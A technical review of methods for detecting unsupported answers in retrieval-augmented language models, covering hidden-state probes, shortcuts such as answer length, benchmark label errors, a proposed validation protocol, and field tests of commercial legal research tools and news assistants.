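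### Predicting errors from the question alone

TPA and ARC-JSD both need a finished answer. Other researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier of a model's hidden states, on the last token of the question. In an early example, *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a probe to predict which of Llama-2-7B's responses would be poor, with an average accuracy of 84.3% across 15 types of task. The model answered using only its stored knowledge. The researchers labeled the responses with three automatic measures and left those on which the measures disagreed unlabeled, which probably made the prediction easier.

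The probe transferred badly between tasks. When trained on question answering, it was 73.3% accurate on new question sets and 65.1% accurate on translation. When trained on translation, it was only 37.5% accurate on question answering, worse than a coin toss. Ji and colleagues also used Mistral-7B's hidden states to predict Llama-2's errors. For question answering, accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 81.0%, so much of what the probe detects is probably the difficulty or type of the question rather than what Llama-2 in particular knows.

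Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this more carefully with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe is a single direction in the hidden states, from the average for questions the model got wrong to the average for those it got right:

w = average(right) − average(wrong)

score = (h − midpoint of the two averages) · w / ‖w‖

The probe was trained on trivia questions and compared with the model's stated confidence and with classifiers that had only a numerical representation of the question's text. On new trivia questions, a text classifier did slightly better than the probe. On subjects other than trivia, the probe's AUROC was higher than the best alternative's, by 5 to 18 points on which country a city is in and by 10 to 22 points on people's birth years. The hidden state therefore seems to contain some information about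 the model's own knowledge that the question's wording lacks. Training the probe on 160 labelled questions was enough to give robust results.

The probe performed close to chance on school mathematics problems. Probes also appear to predict less well when a model reasons at length before answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.64 for a linear probe on gpt-oss-20b at its highest reasoning setting. A small neural network reached 0.76 but did worse than the linear probe on a related task. A hidden state recorded before the reasoning begins may contain little information about how the reasoning will turn out.

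These probes have a more basic limitation for RAG, because the tests gave the models no documents. Even when documents are provided, the hidden states of the question cannot reflect them if the question comes first. A low probe score suggests that the model lacks the answer in memory, which could help a system decide whether to search. But a model can use documents to give a well-supported answer about an unfamiliar subject, and it can also override a good document when it knows the subject well.

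### How documents move the hidden state

The hidden state at the end of the whole prompt can reflect both the question and the documents. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* compares the final-layer state at that point with and without a document, for Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 and Qwen3-Next-80B. Random documents moved the state furthest. Relevant documents left it close to where it was without any document, even though they add useful information.

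Larger movements, which left the two states less similar, were closely associated with abstention. In the base versions of the models, which abstain much less, random documents caused little movement. A large movement thus seems to occur mainly when a tuned model is about to refuse. This is plausible because the state at the end of the prompt determines the first word of the reply, and refusals start with different words from answers.

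A relevant document let Gemma 3 answer most of the trivia questions it had failed alone, while hardly moving the hidden state. How far the hidden state moves is therefore a poor measure of a document's influence. The paper also interprets small movements as a sign that relevant documents have little influence on questions the model cannot answer alone, but its accuracy figures suggest otherwise.

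Adding three distractors to a relevant document barely changed the hidden states, but it lowered Llama 4's accuracy from 62.8% to 48.4% on trivia questions the model could not answer from memory. With all 20 retrieved documents, accuracy on these questions was 43.8%, while accuracy on questions the model could answer from memory rose from 89.8% to 94.7%.

In Llama 4, the hidden states for random documents separated from the others by about layer 23 of 48. Those for relevant documents and distractors still overlapped at layer 35 and never separated completely. A check on the hidden state might therefore catch random documents fairly early, but it would be less reliable for distractors, which do more harm.

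### Why models answer instead of declining

If hidden states reflect missing information, it is puzzling that models so often answer anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of their questions had no definite answer, some came with a passage that lacked it, and some had a supporting document removed. Just before the model started its reply, they calculated a margin from the raw scores of the possible first tokens:

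margin = highest score of a token that starts an answer − highest score of a token that starts a refusal

The model tends to answer if the margin is positive and to abstain if it is negative. The margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

Suppose a question about the tower's height has a margin of 8 when the page gives the height and 1.5 when it gives only ticket prices. The margin separates the two cases, but it is positive in both, so the model answers both times. Nguyen and colleagues found that the margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91, but was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

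To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward layer. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to open or close all of them. The components that mattered were those whose gates resisted this pressure. They call these components the *commit–abstain circuit*, which made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of the components in each model.

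Components that favour answering generally appeared in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining. The tendency to answer grew over the first 80% of the layers even when the model eventually abstained. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models answer unanswerable questions because the correction in later layers is often too weak to reverse this tendency.

The interventions support only part of this account. As expected, disabling the abstention components changed more decisions from abstaining to answering (17.1%) than the other way (7.8%). But disabling the components that supposedly favour answering also made the models answer more. It changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 3.4% the other way, and lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average. The gates select components by how differently they act on answerable and unanswerable questions, so these components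 may mainly help the model tell the two apart.

Strengthening the abstention components reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised refusals of answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small neural network that used each circuit component's contribution separately cut refusals of answerable questions to 12.7% and raised the accuracy of the decision by 12.2 points. Part of that gain may come from a tuned threshold, since the comparison used a margin of zero. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on the test questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.53 on the same task.

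HaMI, a detector that uses whole hidden states, averaged 0.84, so most of the information is available without identifying a circuit. The circuit-based network was on average 6.9 points more accurate than the zero threshold on two datasets it had not been trained on. All these figures measure whether a system can recognise a question it should decline, and do not cover answers that misread or override a document containing the necessary information.

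## Tests of whether the predictors detect missing support

A detector trained on labelled answers can learn any feature that separates supported answers from unsupported ones. If the unsupported answers in its training data tend to be long or share a style, it can score well without comparing any answer with the retrieved documents. A high AUROC on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a detector measures support.

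### Removing the documents

Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, checked this by taking the documents away. They used teacher forcing, in which a model reads a finished answer instead of writing one, and trained probes on its hidden states and logit-lens readings in three conditions:

- the answer alone;
- the question and the answer;
- the question, the documents and the answer.

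Nobody can tell whether a document supports "The tower is 330 metres tall" without seeing the document. If a probe given only the answer scores well, it must be using something else, such as the answer's wording or information about the subject that the model learned in training.

On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, a probe with all three inputs reached an AUPRC of 0.97. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the signal above the baseline:

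share = (AUPRC with the answer alone − baseline) / (AUPRC with all three − baseline)

The baseline is the score that random guessing would get. If half the answers are hallucinated, the baseline is 0.5 and the calculated answer-only AUPRC is about 0.88.

The share measures how well a probe can do on this dataset without the documents. It does not show how the full probe works, since a probe that compares the answer with the documents could classify many of the answers the same way. Magata and Shimomura describe PHANTOM as a mixed case because the full probe still did somewhat better.

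Two controls checked for simpler faults. The first shuffled the labels at random, which leaves nothing to learn, so a score above the baseline would suggest that information about the test answers had leaked into training. The second removed the wording by replacing each answer with a hash, a meaningless string computed from the text. Both controls indicated that the signal came from the natural sequence of words in the answers. However, ordinary hashes all have the same length, so the second control may not separate the effect of wording from that of length.

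The problem was worst on a test set in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the wrong answers. There, the answer-only probe did nearly as well as the full one. Gemini received the question, the documents and the correct answer, and produced errors of specified types. Machine-written errors may have telltale wording because one model writes all of them to the same instructions, while the correct answers come from elsewhere. If the correct answers look like "330 metres" and the wrong ones like "According to the guide, the tower stands 324 metres tall", a probe can tell them apart by style alone.

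The answer-only effect was much weaker on TruthfulQA, a set of short answers written by people. Adding the question gave a modest but consistent improvement. TruthfulQA has no retrieved documents and covers different subjects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of machine writing.

A stricter test would pair each answer with two sets of documents, one that supports it and one that doesn't. For example, the current guidebook page supports the answer "330 metres" and the 2019 page contradicts it. A probe that sees only the answer would then have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so a predictor could score higher only by using the documents.

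The audit covers trained probes. ReDeEP's external context score and LUMINA's measure of document use cannot be calculated without documents, so they are less exposed to this problem. Each method also measures stored knowledge, and that part could still respond to the answer's wording.

### Answers in the prompt

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares 22 detection methods on six datasets and reports a flaw in four of the datasets, which place both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, the paper's own probe had an AUROC of 0.96, but this fell to 0.62 on answers that the model wrote freely.

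Some of their other figures are inconsistent. For MedHallu, a medical dataset, they give the same probe an AUROC of 0.55 in one table, 0.89 in another and 0.40 in a third. They also conclude that every method is close to chance on RAGTruth, with AUROCs from 0.43 to 0.57, but their main table includes scores of 0.78 and 0.39. They used Llama-3.3-70B, which is not one of the models whose answers Niu and colleagues labelled for RAGTruth. If they generated new answers with it but kept the old labels, any method would be expected to score near chance. The fall from 0.96 to 0.62 is consistent with the answer-only audit, but the RAGTruth result does not establish that detection fails on that dataset.

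### Length as a shortcut

Length is the simplest feature a probe could pick up from the answer. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) compares 15,443 pairs of answers from PHANTOM, each pair with the same question and documents. Hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the others 35.0. Three quarters of the hallucinated answers have at least 55 words, more than twice the median of 25 for the others. Numbers appear in 71.1% of the hallucinated answers and 66.9% of the others, so their presence barely separates the two groups (AUROC 0.52). Length could therefore explain a good part of the answer-only result, but Magata and Shimomura's abstract does not report a length baseline.

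Some effect of length is genuine. If each claim in an answer has an independent probability p of being unsupported, an answer with n claims has at least one such claim with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being unsupported, the chance that an answer contains at least one unsupported claim is 14% for five claims and 46% for 20. A system may reasonably check its long answers first. But length doesn't help it decide which of two equally long answers has support, or which sentence is wrong.

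*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that response length alone often matches or beats more sophisticated hallucination detectors. *HalluCXR* (2026) reports a similar result for models that describe chest X-rays. A classifier that used only length had an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence, the type of question and one other feature raised it only to 0.858. Length did no better than chance (AUROC 0.449) on narrow questions whose replies were all short.

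*The First Token Knows* (2026) checks whether a score based on the model's confidence in the first word of its answer also tracks the answer's length. Wrong answers tend to be longer and less confident, so the score and length would be correlated even if length had no effect of its own. With correctness held fixed, the correlation for a Llama model shrank from −0.16 to −0.02 on PopQA but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on TriviaQA. The score therefore still partly tracked length on TriviaQA.

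*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides answers into four groups by length and calculates AUROC within each. Its internal detector scored between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group, so length cannot explain most of its success. Among the longest tenth of answers, the AUROC was 0.865, with a margin of 0.08.

Answer length can also distort the labels. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) finds that a model-based checker catches errors in medical answers less often when the answer is longer. If such a checker labeled a dataset, it would mark some long unsupported answers as supported, and a detector that correctly flagged them would be scored as wrong.

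### Different scores for the same method

Published results disagree even when the method, dataset and model are nominally the same. Sun and colleagues and Yeh and colleagues both tested their detectors against a set of rival methods on RAGTruth. These include P(True), which asks a model whether an answer is true and uses the probability of a yes; SAPLMA, a probe trained on hidden states; and Focus, which adjusts token probabilities to give more weight to informative words. The table gives AUROC.

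| Method | Llama-2-7B, Sun | Llama-2-7B, Yeh | Llama-2-13B, Sun | Llama-2-13B, Yeh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Focus | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| SAPLMA | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| ReDeEP, by token | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Chance does not explain the larger gaps. RAGTruth's test set has 450 answers from each model, and about half of Llama-2-7B's are unsupported, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a margin of error of about 0.05. Different data or labels also seem an unlikely explanation, because ReDeEP's own scores nearly match.

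The two papers may have set up the rival methods differently. Sun and colleagues take the probability that the model's first token is "True", while Yeh and colleagues take the probability of "Yes". Whether the prompt for this check included the documents would also matter. Length-normalised entropy depends on how many answers the model samples and how much randomness it uses. Sun and colleagues tuned the rival methods within the ranges given in the original papers, which could have helped some more than others. Both papers describe the methods too briefly to show which of these differences mattered.

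In the January 2025 preprint of ReDeEP, the results for perplexity, length-normalised entropy, SelfCheckGPT and a method called Energy are identical for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B to four decimal places, on both RAGTruth and Dolly (AC). Two models that wrote different answers would almost never match so exactly, so some of the figures probably belong to only one of them. Someone may have copied the rows by mistake, or run the methods twice on the same answers. Neither mistake would explain all of the disagreement with Yeh and colleagues, because the preprint's figure of 0.59 for entropy is far from both of their results.

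These gaps affect how much better a new method looks than its rivals. On Llama-2-7B, ReDeEP leads P(True) by 0.02 in Sun and colleagues' results and by 0.21 in Yeh and colleagues'. Such a lead is convincing only if someone has checked that the rival method was working properly.

### Transfer to other datasets

A detector that has learned patterns specific to one dataset should do worse on another. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) compared detectors on several datasets of questions paired with documents. Its own method attaches a small classifier to a middle layer of a language model and trains the two together, so that the model learns to write good answers and to keep unsupported words distinguishable in its hidden states.

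RAGognize, a successor to HalluRAG, is a training dataset of 18,492 answers that four models wrote without being told to make errors. Half the questions came without the passage that answers them. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the answers, and one person checked 100 of the labels and found an F1 of 95.4%.

| Detector | RAGTruth questions | RAGognize | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.92* | 0.66 | 0.61 |
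| RAGognizer | 0.87 | 0.95* | 0.73 |
| HallucinationProbes | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The figures are AUROCs for whole answers, and an asterisk means the detector was trained on other examples from the same dataset. LettuceDetect, which reads only the text, was the best of the five on RAGTruth and among the worst on the other two datasets. RAGognizer's score dropped less on RAGTruth but fell to 0.73 on HDM-Bench. A builder who chose a detector by its published RAGTruth score could easily pick one that does poorly on other data.

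Even the RAGognize score may come partly from detecting which questions lacked the right passage, rather than which answers were hallucinated. Before the extra training, Llama-2-7B hallucinated on 43.0% of the questions that came with the right passage and 70.9% of those that did not. A predictor based only on whether the right passage was present would have an AUROC of about 0.64 on that model's answers.

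The training also cut Llama-2-7B's hallucination rate from 57.0% to 13.3% and raised the share of questions it declined from 23.0% to 45.2%. Half the questions had no answer in the documents, so much of the improvement came from learning when to decline. The hallucination rate of Qwen3-4B, a newer model, was only 5.6% before training and fell to 3.6%.

Detectors can also learn shortcuts from the question that may not transfer to other kinds of questions. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* (2025) estimates how much of a detector's performance comes from the question alone, and concludes that existing methods rely heavily on the question. For example, a detector might learn that questions about obscure people tend to get bad answers. This would help it on similar questions, but wouldn't help it determine whether a particular answer has support.

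### When documents and memory disagree

Ridder and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to separating whether the documents support an answer from whether the answer is true. They asked the models about popular subjects, which they assumed the models had learned about in training, and gave them documents that agreed with this knowledge, documents that contradicted it, or no documents.

| Detector | Documents agree | Documents contradict | No documents |
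|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| RAGognizer | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| HallucinationProbes | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Perplexity | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

A detector that judges answers by the model's stored knowledge should do much worse when the documents contradict that knowledge. HallucinationProbes' score fell by 0.12, as expected, since its training treats stored knowledge as the main standard. RAGognizer's score fell by only 0.02. That small drop is better evidence that an internal detector responds to the documents than a high score on a single dataset would be.

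The fall without documents is harder to interpret. No answer has support in that case, so the labels can only reflect whether the answer is correct, and predicting correctness is a different task. A detector that measures only missing support would not be expected to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. It would probably help little when retrieval returns nothing, but builders could handle that case with a simple rule.

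### Errors in RAGTruth's labels

Some of a detector's apparent mistakes come from wrong labels. Yeh and colleagues examined 40 of LUMINA's errors on RAGTruth by hand. Annotators had sometimes missed invented details, such as items on a restaurant's menu, and sometimes marked harmless paraphrases as unsupported. In a larger sample, GPT-5 attributed 32% of LUMINA's false alarms and 16% of its missed hallucinations to wrong labels.

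These percentages do not give RAGTruth's overall error rate, because they come only from cases where LUMINA disagreed with the label. GPT-5 may also have misjudged some cases. But even modest error rates matter. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled unsupported that are actually supported, and *b* the share labelled supported that are actually unsupported. If the errors are random, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

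With *a* and *b* both at 0.1, a perfect detector would score 0.90, and one with a true AUROC of 0.85 would score 0.78. Random errors therefore make good detectors look worse and shrink the differences between them. Systematic errors can make a detector look better than it is. If annotators tend to overlook problems in a certain kind of answer, a detector can score higher by learning to overlook them too.

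### Agreement among judges

Many newer datasets rely on language-model judges, and a high rate of agreement with people can be misleading. If 90% of answers are supported, a judge that always replies "supported" agrees with a perfect annotator 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

That judge would have a kappa of 0, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges. According to Mohammadi's summary of their results, raw agreement was higher than agreement corrected for chance, and the ranking of judges changed between benchmarks.

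In Mohammadi's study of partly covered questions, agreement between Mohammadi and the judge depended heavily on the labelling instructions. In the first of three rounds of blind labelling, they agreed on 28 of 30 parts of answers, with a kappa of 0.89. Mohammadi then added a category for answers that use the documents correctly but attach an unsupported claim, and kappa fell to 0.45. Five of the 12 disagreements in that round were Mohammadi's errors. With clearer rules, kappa was 0.52 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.61 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The samples are tiny, but the added category matters most for long answers.

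Changing the judge also changed a comparison between models. When neither model was instructed to keep to the documents, Claude Haiku 4.5's answers scored 10 percentage points higher than Llama 3.1 8B's with Haiku itself as judge (95% interval 1 to 19). With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, the difference was −2 points (95% interval −11 to 8). Haiku may have favoured its own answers, although it was also more lenient than Sonnet towards Llama's.

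A standard metric can be unsuitable for the task even when it works as designed. RAGAS measures the share of an answer's statements that the documents support. It gave all 20 answers that Mohammadi checked less than the maximum score, including five with no unsupported claims. It counted replies such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. A detector trained on these scores would learn to flag correct abstentions.

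### A validation protocol

The following checks would address most of these problems at modest cost.

1. Use answers that models wrote in the ordinary course of answering, with documents from a real retriever, including cases where the documents lack the answer. Have people label at least a sample for support, and report kappa as well as raw agreement. Repeat this check whenever the judge or its instructions change.

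2. Keep all answers to the same question, and all questions about the same documents, on one side of the split between training and test data. RAGTruth has answers from six models for each input, so a random split would put the same documents on both sides. Then hold out a whole dataset, and separately hold out all the answers from one model. Choose every setting and threshold before looking at the held-out results.

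3. Report how well length alone predicts the labels, and train the same classifier on the answer alone and on the question and answer. Give results separately for each task and for short and long answers. If the full detector barely beats these baselines, it may still be useful for sorting answers, but there is little reason to call it a detector of missing support.

4. Check calibration, meaning that about 30% of answers with a predicted risk of 30% should prove unsupported. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and cannot reveal a problem here. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unsupported answers and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. If half the answers are unsupported, as in a balanced test set, 90% of its flags are right. In a system where only 5% are unsupported, the figure is 32%. The builder should therefore set probabilities and thresholds on a sample from the system itself.

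5. Give an uncertainty interval for each score and for the difference between detectors. One method is to draw questions at random with replacement, keep all the answers to each question together, recalculate the difference, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. It does not cover changes in the model over time, so some runs should take place on different days. In one of Mohammadi's cases, a model with randomness turned off answered consistently in nine of ten runs, but when Mohammadi repeated the test six days later, all three new runs gave the opposite answer.

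## Errors found in systems in public use

Builders can test a detector on their own system's records, but outsiders usually cannot, because companies keep the retrieval scores and the model's internal activity private. A lawyer who pays for a research tool, for example, sees only the question, the answer and a list of sources. Researchers and journalists have therefore tested commercial products in law and news by asking them questions and checking the answers by hand.

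### Legal research tools in 2024

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three retrieval-augmented products from the two companies that dominate American legal research. LexisNexis, which had advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, sells Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters sells Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which searches cases and statutes, and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only guides by the company's own lawyers.

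The Stanford-led team registered 202 questions before the test so that nobody could pick questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 had a false premise. The team ran them between March and May 2024. Three people shared the grading. A fourth regraded 48 answers and matched the original grade on 85.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.77.

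An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. The table shows how this rule applies to the Eiffel Tower example.

| Answer | Support and correctness | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 324 m, citing the 2019 page | Supported but incorrect | Hallucinated |
| 330 m, citing the 2019 page | Unsupported but correct | Hallucinated |
| 330 m, citing nothing | Correct, support unknown | Incomplete |
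| The model declines to answer | No claim to judge | Incomplete |

The resulting rates combine missing support with falsehood, so they are not comparable with RAGTruth's.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 words |
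| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% | 175 words |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI had similar hallucination rates across all responses, but Ask Practical Law AI had the higher rate when incomplete answers were excluded. Its small, curated collection seems to have made it answer fewer questions without making its answers more reliable.

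Each overall rate has a margin of error of 5 to 6 percentage points because it is based on about 200 questions. Magesh and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose and say the rates do not estimate how often the products fail in ordinary use.

Westlaw's high rate may partly reflect the length of its answers. If every word carried the same risk, Lexis+ AI's rate of 21% at 219 words would imply the following rate at Westlaw's average length:

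1 − (1 − 0.21)^(350/219) ≈ 31%

Westlaw's actual rate was 44%, so answer length could explain a little under half of the gap. Length cannot explain the results for Ask Practical Law AI, which gave the shortest answers but had the highest rate when incomplete answers are excluded.

### Causes of the legal errors

Each product listed the documents it had retrieved, but not the exact passages that reached the model. Magesh and colleagues compared the documents with the answers and identified four contributing causes, more than one of which can apply to the same answer. The table gives each cause's share of the product's hallucinated answers, with its approximate share of all 202 questions in brackets.

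| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% (8%) | 20% (7%) | 34% (6%) |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% (6%) | 23% (8%) | 34% (6%) |
| Reasoning error | 28% (5%) | 61% (20%) | 49% (8%) |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% (1%) | 0% (0%) | 3% (under 1%) |

Poor retrieval affected a similar share of questions in all three products. Reasoning errors affected four times as many questions on Westlaw as on Lexis+ AI, and they account for most of the difference in error rates between the two. This suggests that retrieval can cause more errors in one product and generation in another, even when both products search much the same body of law.

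The poor retrieval often involved distractors. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. Some of the reasoning errors were plain misreadings. In a case about the online game Second Life, Westlaw reported that the court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights, but the passage only described an announcement by the defendant company.

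Ask Practical Law AI also contradicted its own sources. It answered that courts apply the "undue burden" standard to abortion laws, but the three articles it cited discuss the end of that standard, and one mentions the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. The model may have misread the articles or relied on older training data. An outsider would need access to the retrieved passages and the model to tell which.

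Laboratory tests often exclude errors caused by inapplicable authority, because their designers assume that every retrieved document is true and relevant. Like the 2019 guidebook page, a court opinion can be sufficient context and still be out of date. It can also come from the wrong state. Whether a later court has overruled a case could be a strong predictor of these errors, and legal databases already record this.

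In many answers, Westlaw stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the text and leaves out cases that the database marks as overruled. If so, a legal claim without a citation deserves extra suspicion.

### Question types and false premises

Hallucination was slightly more common on questions that depended on a jurisdiction or date, but it was also common on general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. The products were most accurate on questions with a false premise. This seems to contradict the laboratory test by Do and colleagues, in which GPT-4.1 identified only 2.8% of false premises.

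Differences in grading explain part of the conflict. The legal study accepted a reply that no relevant source could be found, while Do and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a failure. The legal premises were also easier to doubt than the altered names and dates in the laboratory test. Ten of the 22 questions were requests to support an absurd claim, for example that a pedestrian can be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels. GPT-4 handled the legal premises well without searching, so retrieval is unlikely to be the main reason for the good results.

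### Later tests of legal products

The products have changed since 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel in August 2025, and it advises caution with the older results. It also describes an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. This case shows that errors still reach courts, but a single case can't show how often. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) says that studies of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes fast, and that each study covers particular tools on particular tasks.

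The closest thing to a retest is *Benchmarking Legal RAG* by Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), though it covers a different task. They put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the American states to the survey tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing state laws, and checked the answers against tables that government lawyers had compiled.

| System | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers that were right | Share of true "yes" cases found |
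|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA, a research system | 83% | 76% | 87% |

The published error counts imply that "yes" was the correct answer to about 40% of the questions. A program that always answered "no" would have been right about 60% of the time, making it roughly as accurate as both commercial tools.

Westlaw tended to treat any law on the topic as a positive answer. On whether a state can deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, it wrongly answered "yes" for 20 states, often citing laws about child support or other overpayments. These laws acted as distractors, as in the laboratory experiments. Lexis+ AI, by contrast, mostly left out states that belonged on the list. A test for unsupported claims would miss most of these errors, because an omission contains no false claim to compare with the documents.

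Afane and colleagues also compared answers from a survey of all states with those from queries about three states at a time. Lexis+ AI changed its answer in 12 of 24 cases, and its accuracy rose from about 66% to 83% with the smaller query. Westlaw answered "yes" all 24 times in both modes and was wrong seven times, which fits the laboratory finding that consistent answers can be incorrect.

Some of these results may be unfair to the commercial tools. Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from each question. The government tables also had gaps. Of STARA's 181 apparent false positives, 135 were real laws that the government lawyers had missed, and correcting for them raised its accuracy to 92%. The researchers, some of whom had helped to build STARA, did not fully correct the other tools' scores. In a check of three questions,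 3 of 8 apparent false positives from Lexis+ AI were valid, as were 5 of 47 from Westlaw.

Results are better in *VLAIR* (2025), a test by the AI evaluation company Vals AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing which product had written them. On the questions they answered, the three specialist legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. All four scored higher overall than lawyers working without generative AI.

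Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's score did not fall. Multi-hop questions lowered scores by a similar amount in the test by Do and colleagues. One question named the wrong jurisdiction by mistake, and three of the four products detected the error, which is a little more evidence that such systems can detect false premises.

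The accuracy score does not measure whether sources support an answer. When ChatGPT could not find a judgment or law, it sometimes answered from its own knowledge and earned partial credit. Citations had a separate score, on which the specialist tools averaged 6 points higher than ChatGPT. The questions also specified which body of law to search, which made retrieval easier than it might be in practice.

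The choice of products is a larger concern. Vals AI tests only companies that agree to take part and lets them withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is also its customer. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are missing. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public. If vendors withdraw when they do badly, the published scores will overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

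### News answers from AI assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the largest field study of how AI assistants answer news questions. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant issues in 45% of the answers and sourcing problems in 31%.

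The 45% of answers with a significant issue could include accurate ones whose sources were missing or unhelpful. The journalists also assessed context, editorialising, and whether an assistant separated opinion from fact. If every sourcing problem counted as significant, only 14% of the answers had significant issues of other kinds alone. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a summary by one of the broadcasters, describes the 45% as the share of cases in which assistants misrepresent the news, which is too broad if it implies that all those answers were false or unsupported.

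The EBU says the problems appeared in every language, country and assistant tested, but it singles out Gemini for its problems with sourcing. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists sourcing errors that assistants make, including invented links, unverifiable claims about sources, and syndicated stories credited to the wrong outlet. It also lists excessive sensitivity to the wording of a question, which agrees with the laboratory experiments on rewording.

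The October 2025 study followed a smaller BBC study from February 2025. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the October 2025 figures. The assistants have had several new models since those figures came out.

In *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, Jordaan (2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. A detector of unsupported claims would probably miss these failures because the facts are correct.

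### What outside testers can observe

These studies allow tests of some predictors but not others.

| Study | Predictors that outsiders can recover | Important gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Wording and type of question, answer length, citations, some lists of retrieved documents | Passages given to the model |
| Afane and colleagues | Wording of question, cited laws, consistency between query modes | Passages given to the model |
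| Vals AI | Type of question, number of jurisdictions, answer length, citations | Most of the questions, which are private; withdrawn products |
| EBU and BBC | Assistant, country, language, cited sources | Documents retrieved but not cited |

None of the studies provides retrieval scores, token probabilities or hidden states, so their data cannot be used to test perplexity, ReDeEP, LUMINA or TPA on these products. Measuring semantic entropy would mean collecting enough repeated answers by hand through a website, which would be slow. Magesh and colleagues had to paste in every question themselves and did not consistently capture the lists of retrieved documents.

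Citations also do not reliably show what a system retrieved, because the model may have used a document without citing it, or the software may have added the citation after the answer was written. A tester can directly test the answer the user sees by checking whether a cited page supports the claim. But if it does not, the tester cannot tell whether the right passage was missing from the model's input or was present but not used.

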